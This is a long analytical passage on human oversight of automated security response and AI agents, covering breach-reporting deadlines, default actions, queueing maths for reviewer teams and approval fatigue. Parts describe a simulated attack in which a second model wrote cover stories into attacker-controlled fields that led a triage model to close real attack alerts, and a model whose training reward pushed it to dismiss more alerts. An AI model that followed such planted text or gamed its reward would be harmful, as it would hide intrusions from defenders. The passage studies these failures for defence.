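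These deadlines are upper limits. All three laws also require organisations to report without undue delay, so one that knows enough to report after three hours should not wait until hour 24. Reporting helps authorities warn other possible victims, but it doesn't contain the attack, so an organisation could meet every deadline and still lose all its data in the first hour.

The deadlines run from when the organisation becomes "aware", a term that the NIS2 directive doesn't define. A 2024 European Commission regulation (2024/2690) explains the term for cloud providers, data centres, managed security services and some other digital businesses. Under its recitals, an organisation is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred. European data protection authorities apply a similar test to breaches of personal data.

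This makes a slow escalation channel a legal risk. Suppose an analyst becomes reasonably certain of a serious break-in at 2:10 a.m. on Saturday and emails a manager, who reads the message at 9 a.m. on Monday. Neither law makes awareness depend on a manager's knowledge, so a regulator could well count both deadlines from the analyst's conclusion. The early warning would then have been due at 2:10 a.m. on Sunday, and about 17 hours would remain to submit the 72-hour notification.

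The 2024 regulation's recitals call for a timely assessment of any suspicious event, including one that a customer or another outsider reports. The definition therefore doesn't excuse a slow investigation, even though an organisation isn't aware until it is reasonably certain. An email like the one the HSE received from its supplier would call for a prompt assessment under these rules. The case record should show when the first sign arrived, when the assessment began, and when and why someone became reasonably certain. Without those times, the organisation will struggle to show that it didn't delay.

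The EU's AI Act doesn't set a specific time limit for human oversight. Article 14(1), which Besanson quotes, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), they must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Besanson's 600 seconds are one interpretation of these requirements, and he acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how to turn such duties into software rules. Still, it would be hard to call oversight effective if people regularly answered after the harm was permanent.

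An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They probably won't cover most software that sorts security alerts. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Annex III doesn't list purchasing either, so a company that used Besanson's agent could normally choose its own time limit.

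## What the system does while it waits

While a reviewer looks for someone to decide a case, the system needs a default action for the suspicious activity. It can let the activity continue, block an action before it happens, contain the activity in a way that staff can undo, slow it down, or pause everything. The default determines who bears the consequences of a late decision.

| Default action | Example | Who pays for a late answer | What should happen at the time limit |
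|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | A suspicious session stays open | Whoever an attack would harm | The software contains the activity |
| Block | A purchase order does not go out | Whoever needed the order | The software refuses, and the requester may ask again |
| Contain | A laptop loses its network connection | The laptop's user | The laptop stays isolated and the case goes to someone more senior |
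| Slow down | A download drops to a tenth of its speed | The user, and to a lesser extent the victims of an attack | The software contains the activity |
| Pause everything | All of an AI company's evaluations stop | Everyone who uses the system | The pause lasts until a named person approves a restart |

Blocking suits an action that hasn't happened yet. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that starts replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance window. The change may be legitimate, but the software can't determine that yet, so it holds the action until more information is available. When an intruder's session is already open, the realistic choice is to contain it or let it run. Pausing the whole system, as OpenAI is preparing to do automatically with its evaluations, is mainly worth the disruption when nobody knows which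 part is affected.

### Leaving a machine connected or isolating it

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker controls an employee's computer. An attack would do 50 units of harm for every hour the computer stays connected, while isolating an innocent computer costs 5 units an hour in lost work. The expected costs per hour are:

- leave it connected: 0.2 × 50 = 10
- isolate it: 0.8 × 5 = 4

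Isolation is the better default even though the computer is probably innocent. In general, with p as the chance of an attack, H as the hourly harm from an attack and I as the hourly cost of isolating an innocent machine, isolation is cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × I, which is the same as p > I ÷ (I + H).

Here the threshold is 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir got the same threshold for escalating alerts because they also assumed that one mistake was ten times as bad as the other. The formula applies if isolation stops all the harm and lost work matters only when the computer is not compromised. If the work is worth 5 units an hour whether or not the computer is compromised, the threshold rises to 10%.

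The formula doesn't include the length of the wait. After t hours, the harm is 10 × t if the computer stays connected and 4 × t if it is disconnected, so t cancels out of the comparison, and the organisation can choose the default without knowing how quickly anyone will answer. A longer wait does make the wrong choice more harmful. Compared with disconnecting the computer, leaving it connected adds 1.5 units of harm over 15 minutes and 48 over eight hours.

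The length of the wait cancels out only if both losses are proportional to it. Suppose that disconnecting and reconnecting a computer also takes 3 units of IT staff time. The loss from isolation is then 3 + 4 × t, which is less than 10 × t only if the wait is longer than half an hour.

The wait also matters when a single irreversible loss would occur at a known time. Suppose responders find that the computer has a task scheduled to run in three hours. There is a 20% chance that the task is ransomware, which would do no harm until it runs but would then destroy data worth 200 units. If the computer is still connected then, the expected loss is 40 units. The table compares three defaults, with isolation again costing an expected 4 units an hour.

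| Answer arrives after | Leave connected | Isolate at once | Isolate just before the task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 16 | 4 |
| 12 hours | 40 | 48 | 36 |

Isolating the computer just before the task runs is never worse than isolating it at once, and it is better than leaving it connected unless the answer takes more than 13 hours. This supports a default that changes when the time limit expires. The change should come a few minutes early so that, if containment fails and the software reports the failure in time, someone can still unplug the cable. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording the technical result separately from the decision, because a firewall error can stop an action that an administrator has approved.

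Defenders rarely know when an attacker will act. If the loss has about the same small chance of happening in each hour, the expected harm again grows roughly steadily, and the length of the wait matters much less.

The chance of an attack can also change during the wait as new evidence arrives. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) models a company whose customers and attackers come through the same gateway. Blocking the gateway stops both the intrusion and the service, so at each step the defender uses the alerts to decide whether to block it or keep watching. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) proves that the best strategies in several such models have a threshold structure, which in the simplest case means acting once the evidence of an attack passes a certain level. Another observation can be worth waiting for in a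 stopping problem because the block is final, but there is less reason to wait if staff can reconnect the machine as soon as the evidence of an attack weakens.

Slowing the activity down can do less harm than either extreme. Suppose that limiting a download to a tenth of its speed cuts the harm from an attack to 5 units an hour and causes an innocent user 1 unit of harm an hour. The expected harm is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 units an hour, less than half the expected harm from isolation. This works against the theft of a large database, but a short list of passwords would get out within seconds at almost any speed.

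### When nobody answers in time

Like Besanson, Errico would have the software deny a held action when the time runs out. It would also deny further actions when too many are on hold. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose whether an expired request ends or stays on hold. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, adds the option of waiting with one reminder. Denial gives the agent a definite answer, but it can waste a night's work if the user is asleep when the time runs out. Holding the request preserves the work, though the agent may still be waiting in the morning.

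In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), only the held action waits, and the agent can continue with other tasks. A late answer is therefore less disruptive, as long as those tasks don't depend on the held action.

A late approval can also be dangerous if the situation has changed. Suppose an agent asks at 2 p.m. to delete a server that nobody is using. A colleague starts using it at 4 p.m., and the manager approves the deletion at 5 p.m. *Agent-First Tool API* describes software that saves the request and resumes it exactly where it stopped, so the action can't differ from the one the manager approved. But this doesn't check whether the server is still unused. In *Faramesh* (2026), an approval only updates the information the software uses to decide, and the software then evaluates the action again. An organisation could sensibly keep the request unchanged and also recheck the circumstances before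 it runs. It should also cancel open requests when someone stops the agent, as Joshi recommends, or a late approval might restart an abandoned task.

Denying a held action can be unsafe. In the earlier example of the online shop, the held action was to isolate a payment server that seemed to be leaking card data. If the software denied that action after a timeout, the theft would continue. A rule for expired requests should therefore name the system's final state, such as "the server is offline", because "deny" protects the organisation only when the action itself is the danger.

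The reverse problem is whether to release something the software has already contained if nobody responds. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, would let software block a source of traffic without asking anyone if the block expires automatically. This limits the harm from a mistaken block that nobody reviews, and it suits internet addresses, which may belong to someone else a day later. Automatic release is harder to justify for a computer on the company's own network. If nobody has looked at the case for an hour, the chance of an attack is still 20%, and isolating the computer still does 4 units of harm an hour, against 10 for releasing it. Automatic release would treat the lack of an answer as evidence that there was no attack, and an intruder could wait until the isolation expired.

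### Actions approved in advance

Ghanem proposes that an accountable owner, independent of the team that builds or runs the models, authorise automatic containment in advance. The owner defines an "action envelope", a set of actions that the software may take immediately, with limits on each. Every action in the set must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Staff can veto actions as they happen and later audit a sample. Any action outside the set must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the software may not take it.

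How freely the system may take an action depends on the harm if the action is wrong, how easily staff can undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether something independent of the acting model can check the result, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind it. The system may throttle a session without approval. It may isolate a production machine on its own only if the organisation has automatic restoration and has tested it. Otherwise, a person must approve each case. The system may never change the limits on what it can do without approval. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

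Reversibility is harder to judge than it may seem. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) classes cutting off a live session as reversible and destroying a credential as irreversible, and its software must attach a script for undoing each action it proposes. But a script that reconnects an employee can't recover the work she lost. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses a score instead of two classes:

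rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

The score depends on the action's reach (B), the widest reach among the actions available in the same incident (Bmax), and a rating from 0 to 1 of how easily staff can undo that type of action (r). Reversing a configuration change has an r of 0.90, limiting traffic 0.45 and restarting a service 0.10. The software acts alone if the score is 0.6 or more. Limiting traffic scores 0.45 at the widest reach, so a person decides, but 0.725 at half that reach, so the software goes ahead. The ratings come from 30 hand-labelled recoveries from ordinary failures, not attacks. Another weakness is that the formula uses relative reach, and half the widest reach could still be thousands of customers.

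The main objection to approving actions in advance is that people must make the judgement before they know the facts. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. Security software detects files being renamed in bulk on an important server, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account it runs under, which takes down a customer-facing service. The activity was a data migration that the company had approved, but nobody had included it in the rules for automatic isolation. In the paper's analysis, the logs, human override and rollback all work as intended, but the service still goes down.

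Kang and colleagues propose that the software only give advice whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date. That would probably have prevented this outage, but it would also give an attacker a reason to strike during maintenance, or to cut off the feed of planned changes first. They suggest still letting the software isolate a production server if there is a severe sign of ransomware, but the migration might well have met that condition. *SENTINEL-RL* tests each command on a copy of the network, which can reveal that the isolation would cut off an essential server, but not whether the company approved the migration.

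The objection is correct, but it applies to every default. Letting activity continue until someone answers is also a decision that a person made in advance, without knowing the facts of the case. To reduce the problem, the organisation can connect the software to the calendar of planned changes and limit automatic actions to those it can undo quickly. Kang and colleagues add a useful test in which staff rehearse the rollback. If the rollback fails or takes too long, the software may not act alone until a new rehearsal succeeds.

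Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, says in IT-Online that business leaders should name the processes where an AI agent may act immediately, and accept that perhaps one or two percent of its actions will be wrong and that someone will have to reverse them by hand. His figure is an illustration, and the error rate was much higher in the one simulation that tested such actions.

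### Canale's simulation of automatic containment

In November 2026, Canale compared automatic containment with human review in the simulated network described earlier. The test used a two-day run with 73 attacks. Under human review, a person reviewed every alert after a delay that the simulator drew from an assumed pattern of working hours. Under automatic containment, a language model judged each alert. If the model was at least 80% confident that the alert was malicious, the software isolated the machine or account at once. If the model judged the alert harmless, the software closed it. A person reviewed the remaining alerts.

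| Result | Human review of every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16 |
| Wrongful automatic actions per day | None | 2 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped only about half as many attacks. The speed is valuable because 28.7 minutes is almost exactly the average breakout time CrowdStrike reported. But the medians cover different attacks, and the 17 attacks may have been easier to recognise.

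As a rough estimate, if the medians were averages, the contained attacks would have run for a total of 918 minutes under human review (32 × 28.7) and 151 minutes under the automatic policy (17 × 8.9). The automatic policy saved 767 minutes on these attacks but left 15 more uncontained. If each of those ran for longer than about 51 minutes, the automatic policy allowed more attack time overall.

Raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% reduced automatic actions to 14 a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. The stricter rule prevented 0.7 wrongful actions a day, but also about 1.3 correct ones. One innocent target was an engineer whom the software isolated while she was dealing with an incident.

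### The attacks that the model closed

The detection software noticed only 39 of the 73 attacks, which limited both policies. The automatic policy missed more attacks because the model could close alerts. When Canale tested this triage step separately on the same run, Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, leaving 17 of the 39 detected attacks without an open alert. The stronger Gemini 4 closed 21 of those alerts and left 12 attacks without one. Triage did cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three.

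The automatic policy could therefore both isolate machines and close alerts, two powers that an organisation can separate. Isolating a machine is a default action while a person reviews the case, but closing the alert ends the case. A policy that isolated machines on the model's advice and sent every other alert to a person might still have contained most of the 32 attacks that were contained, and stopped some of them sooner. It would have needed about 60 reviews a day instead of six. Canale did not test this combination.

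He did test limits on the model's power to close alerts. A fixed rule let flash-lite close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. Under this rule, it lost 11 attacks instead of 17, but false alarms rose to 7.3 a day. The complete design described earlier, which also gives the model better-prepared alerts, did much better. With that design, Gemini 4 lost none of the attacks left to it in three runs, and lost four in three new runs.

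Even in the three good runs, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed it part of an attack. Each attack had at least one other alert that stayed open, so none disappeared. This protection may be weaker in practice. Canale notes that a real SOC would have to merge related alerts into single incidents to keep the workload manageable, and a model that could close a whole incident could then lose the attack with one mistake.

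An attacker can also encourage such mistakes. In another test, a second model wrote text into fields that an intruder would control, such as a program's name, and tried again after each failure. Within eight attempts, this got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had previously kept open, or 30% with the fixed rule in place. Direct orders to flash-lite rarely worked. The successful entries were cover stories, such as a claim, entered as a program name, that engineers had authorised the session for an urgent repair.

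Training a model to sort alerts can make the problem worse if the rewards misrepresent the consequences of its decisions. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending a false alarm to a person earned 0, and sending an attack earned 0.5. If p is the chance of an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2 × p for closing an alert and 0.5 × p for sending it to a person, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 40%. In the earlier isolation example, action was worthwhile once the chance of an attack reached 9%. Before training, the model closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterward, it closed between 43% and 86% in six runs. The reward is a plausible explanation, but Canale calls it a hypothesis because a fivefold penalty for closing attacks helped in one run and not in another.

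All these results come from one author's simulated environment. The containment test was a single two-day run that apparently used the simpler triage model rather than the complete design, so nobody knows how automatic containment would perform with the better safeguards.

The simulation also contained about 49 attacks a day in an organisation of 200 people, far more than a real one would face. This makes the automatic actions look more accurate than they would be in practice. Two wrongful actions out of 16 is 12.5%, already well above the one or two percent that Slankamenac suggests. If a real company had one attack a month but as many harmless events resembling attacks as the simulation had, the software would isolate about 60 innocent people or machines for every attacker. Canale therefore recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of alerts where confidence is high and a mistake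 would affect little else.

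## How waiting time grows with load

Alerts outside that narrow set still go to a person, who may be busy with another case. An alert's wait depends mostly on the reviewers' spare capacity, and it grows much faster than the workload. In the example below, a 22% increase in cases makes the average wait more than four times as long.

### Three reviewers sharing a queue

Suppose three senior reviewers take cases from one queue in order of arrival and spend an average of 15 minutes on each. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes such a team with five quantities:

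- λ, the arrival rate, is the average number of cases that arrive per hour.
- μ, the service rate, is the number of cases one reviewer can finish per hour, here 4.
- c is the number of reviewers, here 3, so the team can finish at most c × μ = 12 cases an hour.
- a = λ ÷ μ is the workload, expressed as the average number of reviewers it keeps busy.
- ρ = λ ÷ (c × μ) is the utilisation, the share of the reviewers' time that the cases take up.

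If 9 escalated cases arrive per hour, or 216 a day, a is 2.25 and ρ is 75%. That is a heavy flow for most organisations. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at close to 1,000, although it also cites reports of more than 10,000.

A case waits only if all three reviewers are busy when it arrives. The Erlang C formula, named after the telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, gives the probability of this. For three reviewers it is

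P = B ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2 + B), where B = a³ ÷ (6 × (1 − ρ)).

The terms 1, a and a² ÷ 2 are the relative weights of having zero, one or two reviewers busy, and B is the weight of having all three busy. With c reviewers, the first terms continue up to a^(c−1) ÷ (c−1)!, and B becomes a^c ÷ (c! × (1 − ρ)).

At 9 arrivals an hour, B is 7.59 and P is 7.59 ÷ 13.38, or 57%. The average wait before a reviewer opens the case is

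W = P ÷ (c × μ − λ) = 0.57 ÷ 3 = 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes.

Zukerman (2013), in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*, gives the average wait as the probability that everyone is busy (P) divided by the spare capacity, so the wait grows quickly as spare capacity shrinks. When arrivals rise to 11 an hour, P rises only to 85%, but spare capacity falls from three cases an hour to one, and the average wait reaches 51 minutes.

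The share of cases that wait longer than t hours is P × e^(−(c × μ − λ) × t). *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) derives this formula for requests to a language model. The table applies both formulas to the three reviewers.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Share waiting over 2 minutes | Wait that 95% of cases stay within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2 minutes | 19% | 16 minutes |
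| 9 | 75% | 11 minutes | 51% | 49 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 21 minutes | 66% | 79 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 51 minutes | 82% | 170 minutes |
| 12 or more | 100% or more | No limit | Approaches 100% | No limit |

The thirty-minute budget for a break-in left only two minutes for waiting. Even when the reviewers are idle half the time, about one case in five waits longer than that. Opening 95% of cases within two minutes at 9 arrivals an hour would take six reviewers, each busy less than 40% of the time. A manager who judges a team by how busy it is would probably cut those posts.

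At exactly 12 arrivals an hour, capacity matches demand on average, but the backlog still grows without limit because reviewers can't make up the time they lose when the queue is empty. At 13 an hour, the backlog grows by about one case an hour.

Sharing a queue also shortens the wait. If each reviewer had a separate queue with three arrivals an hour, utilisation would still be 75%, but the average wait would be 45 minutes instead of 11, because some cases would wait for a busy reviewer while another was idle. An organisation that assigns each customer or system to a named reviewer may be accepting this delay without knowing it.

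### Erlang C in SARC

Besanson uses the same formula in SARC to check whether people can keep up with an AI agent's requests. In his version, λ is the rate at which the agent escalates and c is the number of operators on duty. Oversight fails if utilisation reaches 100% or if the average wait exceeds the reversibility window. An organisation can therefore estimate whether it has enough operators before it deploys an agent.

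W covers only the time before a review begins, so the test leaves out the review itself. At 9 cases an hour, the three reviewers would take an average of 26 minutes to answer, 11 of waiting and 15 of review. Erlang C also gives the share of cases that would wait longer than a set limit. At 6 cases an hour, the average wait is about 2 minutes, well within the 600 seconds (10 minutes) allowed in Besanson's purchasing example, but 9% of cases would wait longer than the limit. His software would refuse those orders before anyone had opened them. The true share would be a little lower, because each refused order shortens the queue for the rest.

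Automatic refusal also keeps the queue from growing without limit. If 16 orders arrive per hour and the team can handle 12, at least a quarter of the orders get no answer, but the backlog stays short. Anyone monitoring only the backlog would miss the unanswered orders. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, avoids this by counting an alert as expired if nobody has resolved it when its window closes.

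One of Besanson's remedies for late answers is to tighten the trigger so that the agent escalates earlier. He also points out that a tighter trigger raises λ. If λ rose from 9 to 11 cases an hour, the average wait would grow by 39 minutes, and the agent would have to escalate at least that much earlier to offset the delay.

He also argues that a saturated channel may benefit more from an agent that anticipates the rules and halves its escalations than from extra staff. This depends on how many staff the organisation adds. At 11 arrivals an hour, halving the escalations cuts the average wait from 51 minutes to 1.8 minutes, compared with 4.9 minutes for one extra reviewer and 1.2 minutes for two. Halving the escalations may well be cheaper than hiring even one reviewer.

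### Bursts

These averages assume that cases arrive at a steady rate. Suppose arrivals rise from 9 to 20 an hour for two hours. Forty cases arrive and the reviewers finish 24, which leaves a backlog of roughly 16. When arrivals return to 9 an hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only three cases an hour, so clearing it takes another five hours and twenty minutes.

A case that arrives at the end of the burst waits at least 80 minutes, because the team needs that long to finish 16 others. The disruption lasts more than seven hours, and the 88 cases that arrive during it wait on average about 40 minutes longer than usual. If cases normally arrived at 11 an hour, the backlog would take 16 hours to clear.

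Daily figures would not show the cause. Over 24 hours, arrivals average just under 10 an hour, and Erlang C gives a wait of 20 minutes at that rate. A manager could see 83% utilisation and conclude that the team had enough capacity.

The less spare capacity a team has, the longer a burst of alerts affects it. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models a SOC that receives 1,919 alerts an hour and can process 1,920. Its usual queue of 1,175 alerts is only about 37 minutes of work. The small spare capacity is a more serious problem, because at one alert an hour the SOC would take 100 hours to clear 100 extra alerts.

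Managers at the US Army Research Laboratory told the researchers that they would respond to such a disruption by first using the 20% of analysts' time normally kept for other work, then helping to clear the alerts themselves, and finally calling in extra analysts. The first step alone would raise capacity to 2,400 alerts an hour and clear the 100 extra alerts in about 12 minutes.

Attacks produce bursts of alerts for several reasons. One intruder can set off many alerts, as in the November 2021 break-in at the Illinois centre. When someone publishes a new software flaw, many attackers may start looking for it at once. An attacker can also set off a flood of alerts to keep the reviewers busy.

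Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, measured this unevenness on the network of a large US public university. Over about two months, the 120 sensors recorded an average of 5.64 critical alerts per minute, with 1,225 in the busiest minute. The standard deviation was 14.3, compared with the roughly 2.4 (the square root of the average) expected if alerts were independent and arrived at a constant rate.

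The severity groups in the paper's table add up to 368 million alerts, but the stated total is 251 million. The total and the average for critical alerts agree with each other and with the length of the study, though. These figures count raw alerts, before anyone has merged or dismissed them. If analysts combine 1,000 linked alerts into one case, the senior reviewers see one arrival, so a burst of alerts doesn't necessarily become a burst of escalations.

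Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently of one another, so that a new case typically finds the team no busier than usual. In a burst, however, most cases arrive when the team is already overloaded, so the formula underestimates the wait. Clustered arrivals are also hard to model. Gurjar and Camp first tried a model in which each alert makes further alerts more likely, but it fitted only some subsets of their data.

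### Uneven review times

Erlang C also assumes a particular spread of review times, with a standard deviation equal to the mean. For a single reviewer, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula allows any spread:

W = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + C²) ÷ 2 × m

Here m is the mean review time and C² is the squared coefficient of variation, the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. C² is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 under Erlang C's assumption.

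One reviewer who receives three cases an hour and spends an average of 15 minutes on each has a utilisation of 75%. The average wait is 22.5 minutes if C² is 0, 45 minutes if it is 1, and 112.5 minutes if it is 4. Raising C² from 1 to 4 multiplies the wait by 2.5 at any utilisation below 100%, even though the total amount of work stays the same.

A C² of 4 is plausible. It would result if nine cases in ten took 5 minutes and the tenth took 105, which also gives an average of 15 minutes. The long cases would then take up 70% of the reviewer's working time. If a new case arrives while she is busy, there is a 70% chance that she is working on a long case, with an average of 52.5 minutes left. Including the short cases, the average time left is 37.5 minutes, two and a half times the 15 minutes it would be if C² were 1.

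Zukerman derives the formula from this remaining time. A new case waits for the current review to end and then for every case ahead of it in the queue. The reviewer is busy 75% of the time, so the wait for the current review averages 0.75 × 37.5 = 28.1 minutes. Dividing by 1 − ρ, which is 0.25, accounts for the cases ahead and gives an average total wait of 112.5 minutes.

With three reviewers, one long case blocks only a third of the team, but a common approximation still multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + C²) ÷ 2, which would raise the 11-minute wait in the earlier example to 28 minutes.

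Little is known about how much security reviews vary in length. *PixSim* assumes a median review of 6 minutes and a spread that gives a C² of 0.43, but acknowledges that these figures have no public source. If they were right, waits would be about 28% shorter than Erlang C predicts. An organisation can calculate C² from its own case records if they show how long someone worked on each case, not just how long it stayed open.

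### When AI lengthens the queue

An AI tool can shorten the average review while making review times more uneven. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to work out when the queue gets longer as a result. In the paper's model, the AI drafts an answer and a person checks it. The person misses some errors, which come back later as extra work for the same team.

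In the main example, a task takes an average of one hour without AI, and C² is 0.10. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft. In 15% of cases the person misses an error, which takes about two hours and twenty minutes on average to correct. The average human time per task falls to 51 minutes, but C² rises to 1.25. The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Tasks per hour | Average wait without AI | Average wait with AI | Wait and work without AI | Wait and work with AI |
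|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes | 93 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 0.76 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes | 165 minutes | 156 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes | 357 minutes | 238 minutes |

At half load, AI cuts the work per task by 15% but makes the average wait more than a quarter longer. The effect reverses above 0.76 tasks an hour, when the team without AI is close to full capacity and every minute saved has more value. In general, AI shortens the wait if

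(1 + C² with AI) ÷ (1 + C² without) < (m without ÷ m with AI)² × (1 − ρ with AI) ÷ (1 − ρ without).

In the example, the left side is about 2.05. The right side is 1.59 at 0.5 tasks an hour, so AI lengthens the wait, and 3.25 at 0.9 tasks an hour, so AI shortens it.

Bartolucci and Vivo concentrate on the wait before work begins, which makes AI look worse than it would to someone waiting for the result. When the time spent on the work is included, the two methods take equally long at half load, and AI never adds much more than a minute at any load in this example. The first answer comes sooner with AI, after about 72 minutes instead of 93, though 15% of those first answers are wrong.

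AI can also help an overloaded team keep up if it reduces the total human time per task, including corrections. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the team can keep up only if more than 61% of tasks go through the AI. At 1.2 an hour, the team would fall behind even if every task did.

In the model, the wait is shortest when the AI handles either every task or none, provided the tasks are all alike and the team can keep up either way. Security cases are rarely alike, so having the AI handle only some of them often makes sense. In the earlier example with one reviewer, suppose the AI correctly settles all the five-minute cases without human help. The reviewer's average review time rises from 15 minutes to 105, but the wait falls from 112.5 minutes to 58. Average review time would be a poor measure of whether the AI had helped.

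Bursts of arrivals add to the delay caused by uneven review times. Bartolucci and Vivo cite an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman that replaces the 1 in (1 + C²) with the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. Irregular arrivals then lengthen the wait as much as equally irregular review times do. But the approximation treats each gap as independent of the last, so it understates the effect of a burst that lasts for hours.

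The paper is theoretical, and the example's numbers do not come from a real workplace. Its biggest weakness for security is that it assumes escaped errors return as work. If a reviewer accepts an AI draft that wrongly dismisses an attack, no work may come back until the damage is done, so the mistake makes the queue look shorter. Bartolucci and Vivo make a similar point about organisations that push corrections onto customers or other teams, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out attackers who look for gaps in the checking.

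### Which case goes first

So far, reviewers have taken cases in order of arrival. This is simple and treats everyone alike, but it makes an active break-in wait behind a dispute about a locked account. The usual alternative is to divide cases into priority classes and always take the most urgent class first.

Suppose three of the cases that arrive each hour are urgent and the rest are routine. There are still three reviewers, and both kinds of case take an average of 15 minutes to review. The table gives the average waits.

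| Rule | Urgent, 9 arrivals an hour | Routine, 9 arrivals | Urgent, 11 arrivals | Routine, 11 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 51 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Urgent first, after the current review | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Urgent first, interrupting if necessary | 18 seconds | 17 minutes | 18 seconds | 70 minutes |

Giving urgent cases priority shifts waiting to routine cases without reducing the total. It protects urgent cases well, even near full capacity. But at 9 arrivals an hour, 42% of urgent cases still wait more than two minutes if reviewers finish their current case first, compared with only 3% if urgent cases can interrupt. The calculation optimistically assumes that a reviewer can resume an interrupted case without losing any time. Interruptions may also affect her judgement.

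The benefit also depends on correct labels. At 11 arrivals an hour, a real attack that the software has labelled routine waits 17 minutes longer than it would if cases were handled in order of arrival. An organisation whose severity labels are unreliable could be better off with fewer classes.

When arrivals exceed capacity, the excess builds up entirely in the routine backlog. Suppose 13 cases arrive each hour, 3 of them urgent. Urgent cases wait about 7 minutes on average, while the routine backlog grows by one case an hour. After two days, routine cases wait almost five hours, and the wait keeps growing. If urgent cases alone reached 12 an hour, the reviewers would never have time for routine cases.

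A finer ranking can leave some cases waiting indefinitely even sooner. If the software gives each case its own risk score and reviewers always open the highest one, newer cases keep overtaking those at the bottom. At 13 arrivals an hour and a capacity of 12, the lowest-scoring 8% of cases would never be opened. The average wait of completed cases would not include them, but the "uninvestigated rate" that Ndichu and colleagues define would count them, because it is the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision.

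Raising a case's priority as it waits prevents newer cases from overtaking it forever. Suppose an urgent case starts with 100 points and a routine one with 40, and both gain a point for every minute they wait. A routine case then goes ahead of any urgent case that arrives more than an hour after it. The organisation sets the 60-point gap according to how much longer it is willing to let a routine case wait than an urgent one.

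Under a lasting overload, this rule also delays urgent cases. After two days at 13 arrivals an hour, routine cases would wait almost four hours, about an hour less than under strict priority, but urgent ones would wait almost three hours instead of 7 minutes. That is far too long for a suspected break-in. An organisation could let routine cases gain priority only among themselves and reserve one of the three reviewers for them. The other two could still handle three urgent cases an hour, and an attacker who triggered a flood of urgent alerts could not stop all work on routine cases.

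## How overloaded reviewers fail

The queueing formulas assume that reviewers are just as careful when the queue is long, but reviewers can shorten a queue by checking less. If the three reviewers who receive 11 cases an hour spent 12 minutes on each one instead of 15, the average wait would fall from 51 minutes to 8. Nobody could tell from the shorter wait what the reviewers had missed. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, congestion can make it rational to check less.

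Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody decides, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the accuracy that analysts lose during a shift. They write the loss of accuracy as

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t),

where Q(t) is the share of correct decisions after t hours. An analyst who is right 95% of the time at the start of a shift and 85% of the time six hours later has lost ten percentage points. Fatigue sets in when at least one of the three quantities exceeds what the organisation tolerates. The practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed believed that constant false positives made their decisions worse, but interviews can't show by how much.

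An overloaded reviewer can approve requests without reading them, dismiss alerts in bulk, hold back a doubtful case for fear of raising a false alarm, or escalate everything so that someone else is responsible. These failures need different remedies, and some remedies for one failure make another worse.

### Approving without reading

The best figures on careless approval come from coding agents, because their developers can count how often users approve requests. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

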